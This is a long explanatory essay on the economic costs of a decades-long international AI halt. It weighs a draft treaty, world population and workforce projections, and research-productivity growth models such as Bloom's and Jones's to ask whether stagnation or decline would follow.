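# Stagnation and civilizational decline as costs of a decades-long AI halt

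## What a decades-long halt would stop, and the argument that it costs too much

An AI halt is an enforced worldwide stop, lasting decades, to building more capable general AI. A pause is the same kind of stop for months or a few years. General AI means systems like the chatbots and software agents of the 2020s, which can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. People who want a halt worry that this work will lead to advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, including research. Superintelligence is the far end of that range. They think nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and that a failure could kill everyone.

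Some opponents of a halt doubt that governments could enforce it, and some think its supporters exaggerate the danger. Others object to what society would lose even if enforcement worked perfectly. They point out that birth rates have fallen across much of the world, growth has slowed, and finding new ideas takes more and more researchers. If they are right that these trends lead to a long decline, a society that gives up advanced AI for decades may be giving up its best chance of avoiding it.

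### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit best known for its warnings about superintelligence. In November 2025, members of its governance team published a draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a new model, ban research that makes general systems more capable or much cheaper to train, and put nearly all AI chips under inspection. They would respond to states that defied the ban with sanctions first, and with sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort.

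The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop AI development well before that point. Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. The halt would therefore also block the kind of AI that could make up for a shortage of human researchers.

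They propose decades mainly because alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is probably hard, and because it is hard to tell when someone has solved it. They grant that a five-year halt might cut the risk substantially compared with the present race. But it might also be too short, and leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always end it early. They would also want years to deal with problems that a quick technical success would not solve, such as mass unemployment, human misuse of AI and the concentration of power in a few hands. "Decades" is therefore a precaution against uncertainty rather than an estimate of how long alignment will take, and the draft gives no specific number.

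If AI systems could do the alignment research, a halt might need to last only a few years, and most of the objection about cost would no longer apply. Anthropic has a team working towards this, and OpenAI once had one. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to bet on it. Early systems may not be skilled or trustworthy enough, and more skilled ones bring more of the danger that the research is supposed to remove.

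Their conditions for lifting the halt are demanding, though they leave the details open:

- a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems
- an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project that would then proceed with care

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the balance of power. Formally, the treaty has no end date, with a review conference every three years. Amendments need consensus on an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block a loosening the other wanted. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips as part of withdrawing.

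The economic effects of a halt would depend at least as much on what stayed legal as on what was banned. The treaty would permit and encourage research on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one domain, such as protein structure, weather or driving, that cannot do general work. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The coalition's technical body could also let a self-driving or medical project exceed the training cap under supervision.

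Existing models, the general systems trained before a halt begins, would also stay in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more computing power to train than their cap would allow for new ones. Developers had released many of these openly, so nobody could recall them. Owners could keep running them in inspected data centres but could not train them much further. Users might still find better ways of instructing an old model, and the technical body would monitor how much that improved its performance.

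That exemption depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement that running the models available in August 2025 would do little to bring superintelligence closer. If a halt began with models that could substantially automate AI development, they write, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A later start would therefore leave the world with more capable models, but it would also give inspectors more reason to restrict their use.

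The draft acknowledges that a halt would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end America's technological lead, and add some risk of authoritarian abuse. It accepts these harms on the grounds that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the AI industry discussed something much milder than a decades-long halt. More than 1,200 laboratory employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), and in September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Even the hardest step in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan, a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves, would let progress continue at a rate he called "only somewhat fast" (ABC News,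 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

### Late benefits, stagnation and decline

People who say that a halt would cost too much may mean any of three outcomes, and they often switch between them.

The mildest harm from a halt is that benefits arrive late. Suppose advanced AI would have produced a treatment for Alzheimer's disease in 2040, and a 20-year halt delays it to 2060. People who fall ill in between lose a great deal compared with a world without the halt. But the economy may still grow at its ordinary pace, and nobody need be worse off than people are today.

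Stagnation means that growth in output per person falls to near zero while living standards hold. The comparison is with the ordinary growth that rich countries had before anyone counted on advanced AI. A halt produces stagnation only if that growth was going to run out anyway and AI would have kept it going.

Decline is a sustained fall in living standards, in knowledge or in the ability of institutions to function, short of sudden collapse. In a declining society people are worse off than their parents. Hospitals stop working, and engineers no longer know how to build things their predecessors built.

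A slowdown in discovery is evidence of stagnation, but showing that stagnation would lead to civilizational decline requires a further argument about politics, birth rates or the upkeep of complex systems.

### Twenty years, fifty years, or for good

Length matters as much as kind. Take an economy in which output per person would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year. After 20 years of complete stagnation people are about a quarter poorer than they would have been. After 50 years they have less than half. (Both figures assume that growth stops dead on the first day, which hardly anyone predicts.)

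Birth rates also matter more in a 50-year halt than in a 20-year one. Everyone who will be 20 or older when a 20-year halt ends is already alive when it begins, so birth rates during the halt cannot change the size of the adult workforce, only the number of children who need raising and schooling. Over 50 years, birth rates can substantially change the workforce, and a generation of scientists can retire and perhaps not be replaced.

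A permanent halt would mean losing the benefits, not just delaying them. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay of about fourteen years is slightly shorter than the shortest case considered here. The draft treaty's halt could last any of these lengths, since it ends when its conditions are met, which might happen in 2045 or never.

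### The objection in its classic form

The best-known short statement of the objection comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2023 summary of an online debate about pausing AI. If humanity never gets AI, he wrote, "I expect the future to be short and grim." He thought people would most likely kill themselves off with synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms, which could include new pathogens). Failing that, he expected some mixture of economic and technological stagnation, illiberal politics, collapsing birth rates and, more contentiously, genetic deterioration to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century without AI at more than 50%.

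People who quote the passage tend to leave out its context. Alexander expected the slow-moving problems to take a few generations to reach crisis level, and he didn't worry about them much because he expected new technology to overturn the situation first. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds a lot. He also guessed that even drastic limits on computing power could not delay AI past about 2070, which somewhat reassured him. His grim forecast therefore describes a world that never gets AI, and it applies much less to a world that gets it twenty years late. The outcome he ranked as most likely, an engineered plague, does not depend on stagnation.

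Readers objected at the time that his evidence showed progress slowing but gave no reason to expect it to reverse. The argument has still kept its appeal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make superintelligence a subject of concern, has since modelled when to launch it, counting the lives that would be lost by waiting. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people in the far future, have gone further. They consider a future in which humanity permanently forgoes advanced AI and lives on Earth about as well as today for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. They estimate that such a history might realise a billionth of the value that was possible, so they regard permanent stagnation as nearly as bad as extinction and as an existential catastrophe in its own right. This version of the argument has force only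 against a permanent halt, because fifty years is a tiny fraction of 100,000.

### The argument in six premises

Put together from its various advocates, the case against a long halt runs as follows.

1. Without advanced AI, growth is slowing and will go on slowing, because workforces shrink and each new idea takes more research than the last.
2. Nothing else can replace what advanced AI would add.
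3. The resulting stagnation does serious harm, for instance to people who depend on pensions and public health care.
4. Stagnation also raises the chance of something worse, either decline or outright catastrophe.
5. A halt brings further costs of its own, through its controls on chips and research, and through the risk that it spreads to other technologies or never ends.
6. Together these costs outweigh the danger that the halt removes.

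The argument needs all six premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. If growth settles at a low but steady rate, the first premise is false, and the argument shows only that a halt would delay benefits. Supporters of a halt most often attack the second premise. For example, Geoff Ralston (2026) grants in *Stop!*, his November plea to everyone building frontier AI, that there may be short-term economic pain. But he answers that companies can build specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and that the world has only begun to use today's general models. Alexander held nearly the opposite view. Genetic enhancement was the only other technology he could name that might change the outlook as much as AI, and he thought governments were even more likely to ban it.

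Whether stagnation does serious harm depends partly on values. Some economists and ecologists think a rich society can stop growing and live well, and they would accept the forecast of stagnation without being alarmed by it. The claim about decline and catastrophe rests more on history and risk models. A critic of a halt who gave up that claim could still argue that a halt would make people poorer than they might have been, though it would not endanger civilization. Whether that is reason enough to reject a halt depends on how large the danger from AI is.

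If people build AI after a halt, the benefit of the halt is the difference between the risk of building it now and the risk of building it later, with whatever they have learned in between. If the risk today were 20% and a 20-year halt brought it down to 5%, the halt would be worth 15 percentage points of risk, minus any other risks the world faced in those twenty years. Alexander's two figures aren't enough to decide whether a halt is worthwhile, because they cover different outcomes. His 20% is the chance that the world is destroyed, while his 50% also includes countries ending up poor and badly governed, which people might one day recover from.

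## When world population will peak and how fast workforces will shrink

The first premise of the case against a halt depends partly on births. If fewer people are born, fewer will work, and economic growth will have to come from something other than a larger workforce.

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. A population keeps its size in the long run at about 2.1, the replacement rate. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explained to Thompson that this rate exceeds two because mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children. The replacement rate is higher in countries where more children die, so the global rate is slightly above 2.1.

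Fernández-Villaverde estimates that a population keeps growing for another 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, an effect demographers call population momentum. He gives the example of a couple who have one child and whose own parents are still alive. The couple are not replacing themselves, but the family has grown, and it will shrink only when the grandparents die.

### Rival dates for the peak

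In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection is that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to the press release *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024). The United Nations still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report in September 2026, although the consultancy Wood Mackenzie had expected a new revision that July.

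The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, expects a smaller population and an earlier peak than the UN does. Its 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, puts the peak at 9.73 billion in 2064, with a range of 8.84 to 10.9 billion. Projections from the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which breaks populations down by education as well as by age and sex, have tended to fall between IHME's and the UN's.

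The forecasters disagree mainly about how fast fertility will fall in sub-Saharan Africa, where women still have more than four children on average, and whether it will recover in countries where it is already very low. IHME and the Wittgenstein Centre expect a faster drop in sub-Saharan Africa than the UN does because they tie fertility closely to women's schooling and, in IHME's case, to access to contraception. The UN assumes a partial recovery in countries with very low fertility. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared the UN's projections with those of a neural network trained on past fertility data. Of 44 populations that started below 1.5 children per woman, all 44 were still below that level in 2038 in the network's projections, compared with 35 in the UN's. Of 43 populations with moderately low fertility, 14 dropped below 1.5 in the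 network's projections and 7 in the UN's.

Fernández-Villaverde thinks the official figures are too high. He and Patrick Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, and they conclude in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that global fertility is probably already below replacement. They separated a trend common to all countries, which peaked in 1978, from trends specific to each country. Of the country trends, 219 point downward and none is levelling off. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), their model projects that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. That is three decades earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than the peak the UN projects.

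Estimates of current fertility differ much less than those projected peaks. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists estimates of the world's present fertility rate from 2.2 to about 2.3, close enough to replacement that small errors determine whether the world is above or below it. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his projection matches the UN's low-fertility scenario. "We are already fighting about the second decimal," he said, though such small differences add up over half a century. He suspects that the UN finds it hard to change its message after 60 years of warning about a population bomb. That is a guess about motives, but he can also point to large forecasting errors. UN demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, and there were 230,000.

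The campaign group Population Matters replies in *Fact Check* by citing an Our World in Data analysis of the UN's past projections. Most of those for world population came within one or two per cent of later estimates, even three or four decades ahead. Projections for single countries were less accurate, but their errors tended to cancel out in the world total. The record is good, but it is less reassuring if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that fertility is falling almost everywhere at once, because errors cancel only when some projections are too high and others too low.

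The total fertility rate measures births in a single year, so it dips when women postpone children they will later have. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore distinguish it from the number of children each generation of women ends up with. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as postponed births arrive. They say they do not know where fertility will settle, but their best guess is that it stays near 1 child per woman in East Asia, settles around 1.2 in Latin America and holds near 1.5 in northern Europe.

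Much of this dispute matters little for a halt that began in 2027. A 20-year halt would end in 2047, before any of these peaks. A 50-year halt would end in 2077, after the peaks forecast by IHME and by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick but before the UN's. The lower forecasts are lower mostly because they assume fewer future births, and people not yet born could not join the workforce before the late 2040s.

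### Which workforces shrink first

World totals hide the trend in the richest economies and China, which matter most to the objection because they do most of the world's research and are aging soonest. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects the number of people aged 15 to 64 to fall in the richest countries, China and the former Soviet Union while the number over 65 rises. He expects the working-age population to grow by less than 30% up to 2050 in Latin America, South Asia, South-East Asia and the Middle East, and to grow faster only in Africa.

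South Korea is the extreme case, with a fertility rate of about 0.8 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). At that rate, each generation is well under half the size of the one before. In 2043, about three times as many South Koreans will turn 65 as will turn 20. The UN expects the country's population to fall from 52 million to about 22 million by 2100, and Japan's from 124 million to 77 million, according to Population Connection.

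China's fertility rate is now about 1.0, a little below Japan's. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* reported a UN projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100. The decline starts slowly. UN figures mapped in Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) show China losing 11% of its people by 2050, South Korea 12.6% and Japan 14.6%. The European Union's fertility rate is between 1.3 and 1.4, and Italy is projected to lose 12.3% of its people over the same period.

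The United States has a fertility rate of about 1.57 and relatively high immigration. The Congressional Budget Office expects its population to keep growing until 2056, but that population is aging. The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. According to AESG's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), the American ratio barely changed between 1985 and 2005, going from 17.6 to 17.9, then rose to 27.2 by 2025.

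India's fertility rate has fallen just below 2, but momentum will carry its population to about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s before it declines by 12%, according to ThePrint's *India's population to peak at 1.7 billion, in next 35 years*. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for nearly all of the 1.4 billion people the UN expects to be added by 2050. The world will therefore not run short of young workers during a 20- or 30-year halt. Most of them will live in countries that are still poor, and how far they can make up for missing workers elsewhere depends on migration and schooling.

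### What 20, 30 and 50 years would do to a workforce

At a fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is about a third smaller than the last, because 1.4 is two-thirds of the replacement rate of 2.1. The longer fertility has been that low, the sooner employers would notice a smaller workforce.

Suppose that in a simplified country, women have their children at 30, people work from 20 to 64, everyone dies at 85 and nobody migrates. In one version, the population was stable until the halt began, when fertility dropped to 1.4 children per woman. In the other, fertility has been 1.4 for generations.

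| Length of halt | Change in workforce if fertility has just fallen to 1.4 | Change in workforce if fertility has long been 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | none | −24% |
| 30 years | −7% | −33% |
| 50 years | −22% | −49% |

Japan, where fertility has been below replacement since the 1970s, is closer to the right-hand column, and India is closer to the left. A halt cannot affect the number of workers in its first 20 years in either version, but it could change whether machines do the work of the missing people.

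The demographic case against a halt is much stronger at 50 years than at 30. In a country whose fertility has only just dropped, the smaller generations fill only the youngest ten years of working age after 30 years. After 50 years they fill two-thirds of the workforce, and the children of the first small generation, who are a third fewer than their parents, are starting to enter it.

A permanent halt differs from a decades-long one because no technology would ever arrive to change the population decline. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Long-term population projections* that if fertility never rose back towards replacement, four-fifths of all the births there will ever be would already have happened.

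### Aging and output per person

A smaller workforce means a smaller economy, but not necessarily poorer people. Living standards depend on the share of people who work and how much each worker produces.

The share changes less than one might expect, because a country with more retirees also has fewer children. In the simplified country, 53% of people are of working age while the population is stable. Twenty years after fertility falls, the figure has gone up to 57%. After 50 years it is 55%, and if fertility stays at 1.4 it eventually settles at 51%. So a country that has already enjoyed the years with few children and few retirees loses about a tenth of its output per person from that high point, spread over decades. The old-age dependency ratio moves much further, from 44 to 57 after 50 years and to 68 in the long run, which matters for public budgets because governments typically spend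 more on an old person than on a child. The ratio does eventually stop rising, though, even as the population goes on shrinking. (Longer lives would push it up further, and later retirement would pull it down.)

An aging population may also reduce output per worker. In the best-known study of this question, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell compared American states between 1980 and 2010. Young people move to booming states, which can make youth look like the cause of growth, so the researchers used only the part of each state's aging that followed from its earlier age structure. They found that a 10% rise in the share of people aged 60 and over (from 20% of the population to 22%, for example) lowered output per person by 5.5%. Slower growth in output per worker accounted for two-thirds of the loss, and slower growth in employment accounted for the rest. They estimated that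 aging reduced annual growth in output per person by about 0.3 percentage points over the whole period.

If that relationship held for a much larger change, with the share of people over 60 rising from 20% to 30%, output per person would end up about a fifth lower. Over 50 years, that would slow growth by a bit under half a percentage point a year. The loss would be serious but would fall short of stagnation, since an economy that would have grown at 1.5% a year would still grow at about 1%.

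Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026). Using seven decades of data on countries and on local labour markets within the United States, they found that economic growth was no slower in places with lower birth rates. According to MIT's summary, firms short of young workers adopted labour-saving technology, which raised output per worker and average earnings. Countries and regions with fewer births also produced more labour-saving patents. To check that low birth rates were not simply a result of prosperity, they used differences in how many people countries lost in the Second World War, and found that a scarcity of younger people drove the results rather than a smaller population overall.

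These two studies conflict on productivity, and the difference between output per person and output per worker does not explain the conflict. Both effects may be real, because Maestas and her co-authors measured the effect of a growing share of people over 60, while Acemoglu and colleagues measured the effect of having fewer young people, and the two appear decades apart. A halt would leave robots and narrow AI legal, which helps because the technology in the second study was mostly ordinary automation. But past success is weaker evidence for countries with fertility near 1, which are older than almost any society in the data. That success also came while the world's supply of researchers was growing, which may not continue.

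### The reply that technology will change first

Scott Alexander, who made a grim forecast for a world without AI, has also argued against worrying about underpopulation. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), he dismissed the idea that low birth rates could drive humans extinct. He granted that aging would burden the young or force cuts in support for the old, but expected this to "look less like an apocalypse and more like increasing effective retirement ages." He noted that even after a steep fall, East Asia would have 50% more people in 2100 than it had in 1920.

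Some projections have worsened since he wrote. He expected China to have 800 million people in 2100 and world population to grow until shortly after that, while the UN now projects 633 million people in China and a world peak in the 2080s. Populations are still projected to change slowly, as he described, and to remain large in absolute terms.

His main argument, however, was that AI, or failing that genetic engineering for intelligence, would transform the world before 2100, which he called "not a real year." He put the chance that neither would do so at 5 to 10% and saw no reason to think much about it. He also found it odd to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment from automation. Both arguments assume that nobody stops AI. A permanent halt would remove the technology he mainly relied on and make a shortage of workers a more reasonable fear.

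A halt of 20 or 30 years weakens his argument much less. If the halt started in 2027, advanced AI could still arrive in the 2040s or 2050s. By then, most countries that are only now falling below replacement fertility would have lost few of their workers, though South Korea and Japan would already be well into their decline. After 50 years, many more countries would be well into decline too.

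## Why new ideas take more researchers, and what happens when researchers run short

Aging may harm the economy most by reducing the number of researchers. A country that loses a tenth of its workers can make up for them with better machines, but researchers have to invent those machines. Many economists attribute long-run growth to the number of people looking for new ideas. That number has risen steeply since the 1930s, but growth has not sped up, so these economists worry about what will happen when the number stops rising.

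### How much research it takes to keep growing

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) supplied the standard evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. To count researchers, they divided spending on research staff and equipment by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives an equivalent number of people.

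Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Similarly, American corn and soybean yields rose fairly steadily, while the research effort to improve their seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009.

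For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials on each disease. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. An OECD review reports that the number of new drugs discovered per dollar has also fallen dramatically.

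Individual technologies reach their limits and new ones replace them, so the figure for the whole economy matters most. The measure of progress is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, the larger number because growth also slowed. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years. A later study applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same thing, according to the blog Nintil.

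One plausible reason new ideas take more researchers is that people now have more to learn before they can add to what is known. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors start later and work in larger teams as knowledge grows.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had built a model of this kind in 1995. Call the level of technology A and the number of researchers S. Then

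growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder as technology advances.

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, as Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 model. If β is 1, they add the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the growing total. If β is more than 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks. The figures for the whole US economy imply a β of about 3.1, because research effort has had to grow roughly three times as fast as technology.

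For growth to stay steady, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so S must rise as fast as A^β. The number of researchers must therefore grow at β times the growth rate of technology. With a β of 3.1, keeping technology growing at 1.3% a year requires 4% more researchers every year, or seven and a half times as many after 50 years. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology growth would eventually settle at about 0.3% a year.

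### A worked example

Suppose technology is growing by 1.3% a year when a halt begins, and the number of researchers then stops rising.

In this model, A^β is proportional to the total amount of research ever done. With these numbers, the starting level of technology corresponds to about 25 years of work by the current number of researchers (1 divided by 3.1 × 0.013). Fifty more years of work by the same number of researchers brings the total to 75, three times as much. Technology is then higher by a factor of about 1.43, the 3.1th root of three. That is a 43% increase, compared with 92% under steady growth, and technology's growth has slowed to about 0.4% a year.

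If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, all future research adds up to 200 years of work at the starting level. With the 25 years' worth already done, the total can never exceed 225 years' worth, nine times the starting amount. Technology grows as the 3.1th root of total research, and the 3.1th root of nine is about 2, so technology never much more than doubles.

| Number of researchers | Technology after 20 years | Technology after 50 years | Yearly growth by year 50 |
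|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | +30% | +92% | 1.3% |
| Triples over 50 years | +25% | +64% | 0.8% |
| Stays constant | +21% | +43% | 0.4% |
| Falls 0.5% a year | +20% | +39% | 0.4% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so over the length of a halt it hardly matters whether the number of researchers holds steady or slowly declines. Most of the slowdown comes from the end of the earlier rapid growth in that number, and that growth would be hard to sustain even if birth rates recovered tomorrow.

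The length of the halt matters a great deal, though. With a constant number of researchers, technology is about 7% lower after 20 years than it would have been under steady growth, and 25% lower after 50. Output per person would grow somewhat faster than technology in every row, since firms invest more as technology improves. Under these assumptions, a 20-year halt brings slow growth, and by the end of a 50-year halt growth is nearing stagnation.

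### Jones's empty planet

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) put a shrinking population into the model. In his simplest version, every worker also produces ideas, so fewer people means fewer new ideas. Knowledge rises towards a ceiling, and living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

If ideas get harder to find, income per person levels off at 60 to 90% above today's, assuming growth starts at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year. Under Romer's more optimistic assumption that ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), it levels off at 170% above today's. When the population falls by 0.5% a year, half of the eventual gain takes 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find, and around 250 years if they don't.

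If the population stopped growing but did not shrink, people would keep having new ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

People don't get poorer in any of these versions, because knowledge is added but never lost. Jones notes that if knowledge wore away at a constant rate, a shrinking population would see its living standards fall. Tasmania is a partial precedent, since its small, isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years. But a large literate world stores knowledge far better, and Jones suggests that this may be enough to prevent the problem.

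Jones then lets people in the model choose how many children to have. Parents care about their children but ignore the chance that a child will have an idea that benefits everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who takes the value of ideas into account. If the planner takes over early enough, both population and income per person rise forever, an outcome he calls the Expanding Cosmos.

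Even in the good outcome, incomes grow slowly. With Jones's numbers, the population grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%, about the rate that the worked example reaches after 50 years with no additional researchers. (He points out that the model leaves out temporary sources of growth, such as rising education.) People also spend 46% of their time raising and educating children, compared with an eighth when they choose for themselves.

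If the planner takes over late, there are fewer people and more accumulated knowledge. The ideas that one more child might contribute then add less to what is already known, so the planner has less reason to want large families. Past a certain point, that reason is too weak to keep the population growing for good, and the best available policy also ends in the Empty Planet.

Jones's numbers don't imply that a few decades of delay would be irreversible, though this part of his work sounds the most damaging to the case for a long halt. The point of no return comes when productivity growth has dropped to 0.1% a year. If growth starts at 1.3% and the population falls by 0.5% a year, growth takes about 250 years to fall that far in his equations.

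Nothing physically holds people in the trap, either. Growth would start again if they had larger families for some other reason, such as religion or liking children. Jones says that people could also escape if evolution eventually favoured groups that have many children, or if medicine lowered death rates enough for the population to grow despite low fertility. He also says that his results are not a forecast.

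### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

All of this rests on the claim that research has become less productive, which several economists now dispute. The most thorough challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that Bloom and his co-authors observed growth and researchers but not ideas, and assumed that any gap between the two came from ideas getting scarcer. Some value of β will always close the gap, but the required value differs across industries and periods, which fits poorly with the assumption that β is a constant.

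Fort and her co-authors linked patent records to census data on American firms from 1977 to 2021, including the many companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. Patents per research dollar had fallen among listed companies, as earlier economists had found, but had risen among all firms taken together. In the late 1970s a firm that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Patents were also associated with faster growth in a firm's sales per worker, and that link did not weaken over time.

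Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms never patent many of their best ones, and rules and habits about patenting change. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system could be getting scarcer and could matter more for growth. They tried to account for changes in patenting, and the steady link between patents and sales is some evidence that patents haven't become worthless. Their estimates do not show that research spending caused the extra patents, though it is hard to think of a distortion that would grow steadily for 40 years.

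But their data contain the same puzzle as Bloom's. Research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. Fort and her co-authors attribute the shortfall, especially after 2002, to forces that affected all firms regardless of their own patents. They can't identify those forces, which may include regulation, a lack of competition, or firms learning less from one another's inventions.

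Which of these explanations is right affects the case against a halt. If bad regulation is holding growth back, governments could raise growth without AI, and extra researchers of any kind would help less than the equation implies. If firms are learning less from each other, society is getting less out of each invention, and Jones's equation may still describe the total fairly well even though it gets the cause wrong.

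A study of manufacturing points towards something like the second explanation. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, found that an additional dollar of research now raises a firm's output by much more than it used to. But rivals' research has also become more effective, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner. Firms then have to do more research to stay ahead, and less of what they spend turns into lasting growth. The magazine Asterisk has made the related suggestion that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

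A different criticism, from Ekerdt and Wu in 2024, is that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, so the average researcher becomes less productive even if ideas are no harder to find. This effect stops once research's share of the workforce stops growing. If they are right, part of the measured decline is temporary, and the true β is lower than 3.1.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early draft of Bloom's paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. A team that adds the same amount to human knowledge every year would look less and less productive by this measure. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but growth would still slow. With a β of 1, which describes such a team, a constant number of researchers would raise technology by 65% over 50 years, and yearly growth would drop to 0.8%.

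The method Bloom and his co-authors used to estimate β also has technical faults. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of such methods, advises against it because it relies on an approximation that may not hold and works poorly with noisy data. The survey still finds that the method gives good results in the cases where Bloom and his co-authors applied it.

The value of 3.1 is therefore uncertain, and the true value could well be lower. But a constant number of researchers could sustain steady growth only if β were zero, which is hard to reconcile with decades in which research effort multiplied and growth didn't, unless something else was slowing growth the whole time.

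### Where more human researchers could come from

The number of researchers has plenty of room to rise even while the population falls, because only a small fraction of people anywhere do research. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. The same question applies to Africa, where most of the coming growth in young workers will take place.

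If the world tripled its number of researchers over 50 years, as in the second row of the table, technology would end up 64% higher instead of 43%, and it would still be growing by 0.8% a year. This would make up less than half of the shortfall from steady growth, but it would prevent stagnation throughout a long halt. Tripling the number of researchers would take several decades of good schooling in places that now have little of it, and some gifted people will prefer other work.

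Rich countries have already used up many of such gains. Growth in the United States since the 1950s has come largely from rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of people doing research. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, published on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner highlights Jones's estimate that such temporary sources supplied 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in income. They are temporary because years of schooling can't keep rising forever and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%.

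Better education could in principle permanently make up for having fewer researchers, but Jones calculates that each generation would have to get a constant percentage more out of the same 16 years of schooling than the last, indefinitely. He knows of no evidence that this happens. More schooling can therefore raise growth for several decades, which is long enough to matter for a halt, but it doesn't change the model's long-run outcome.

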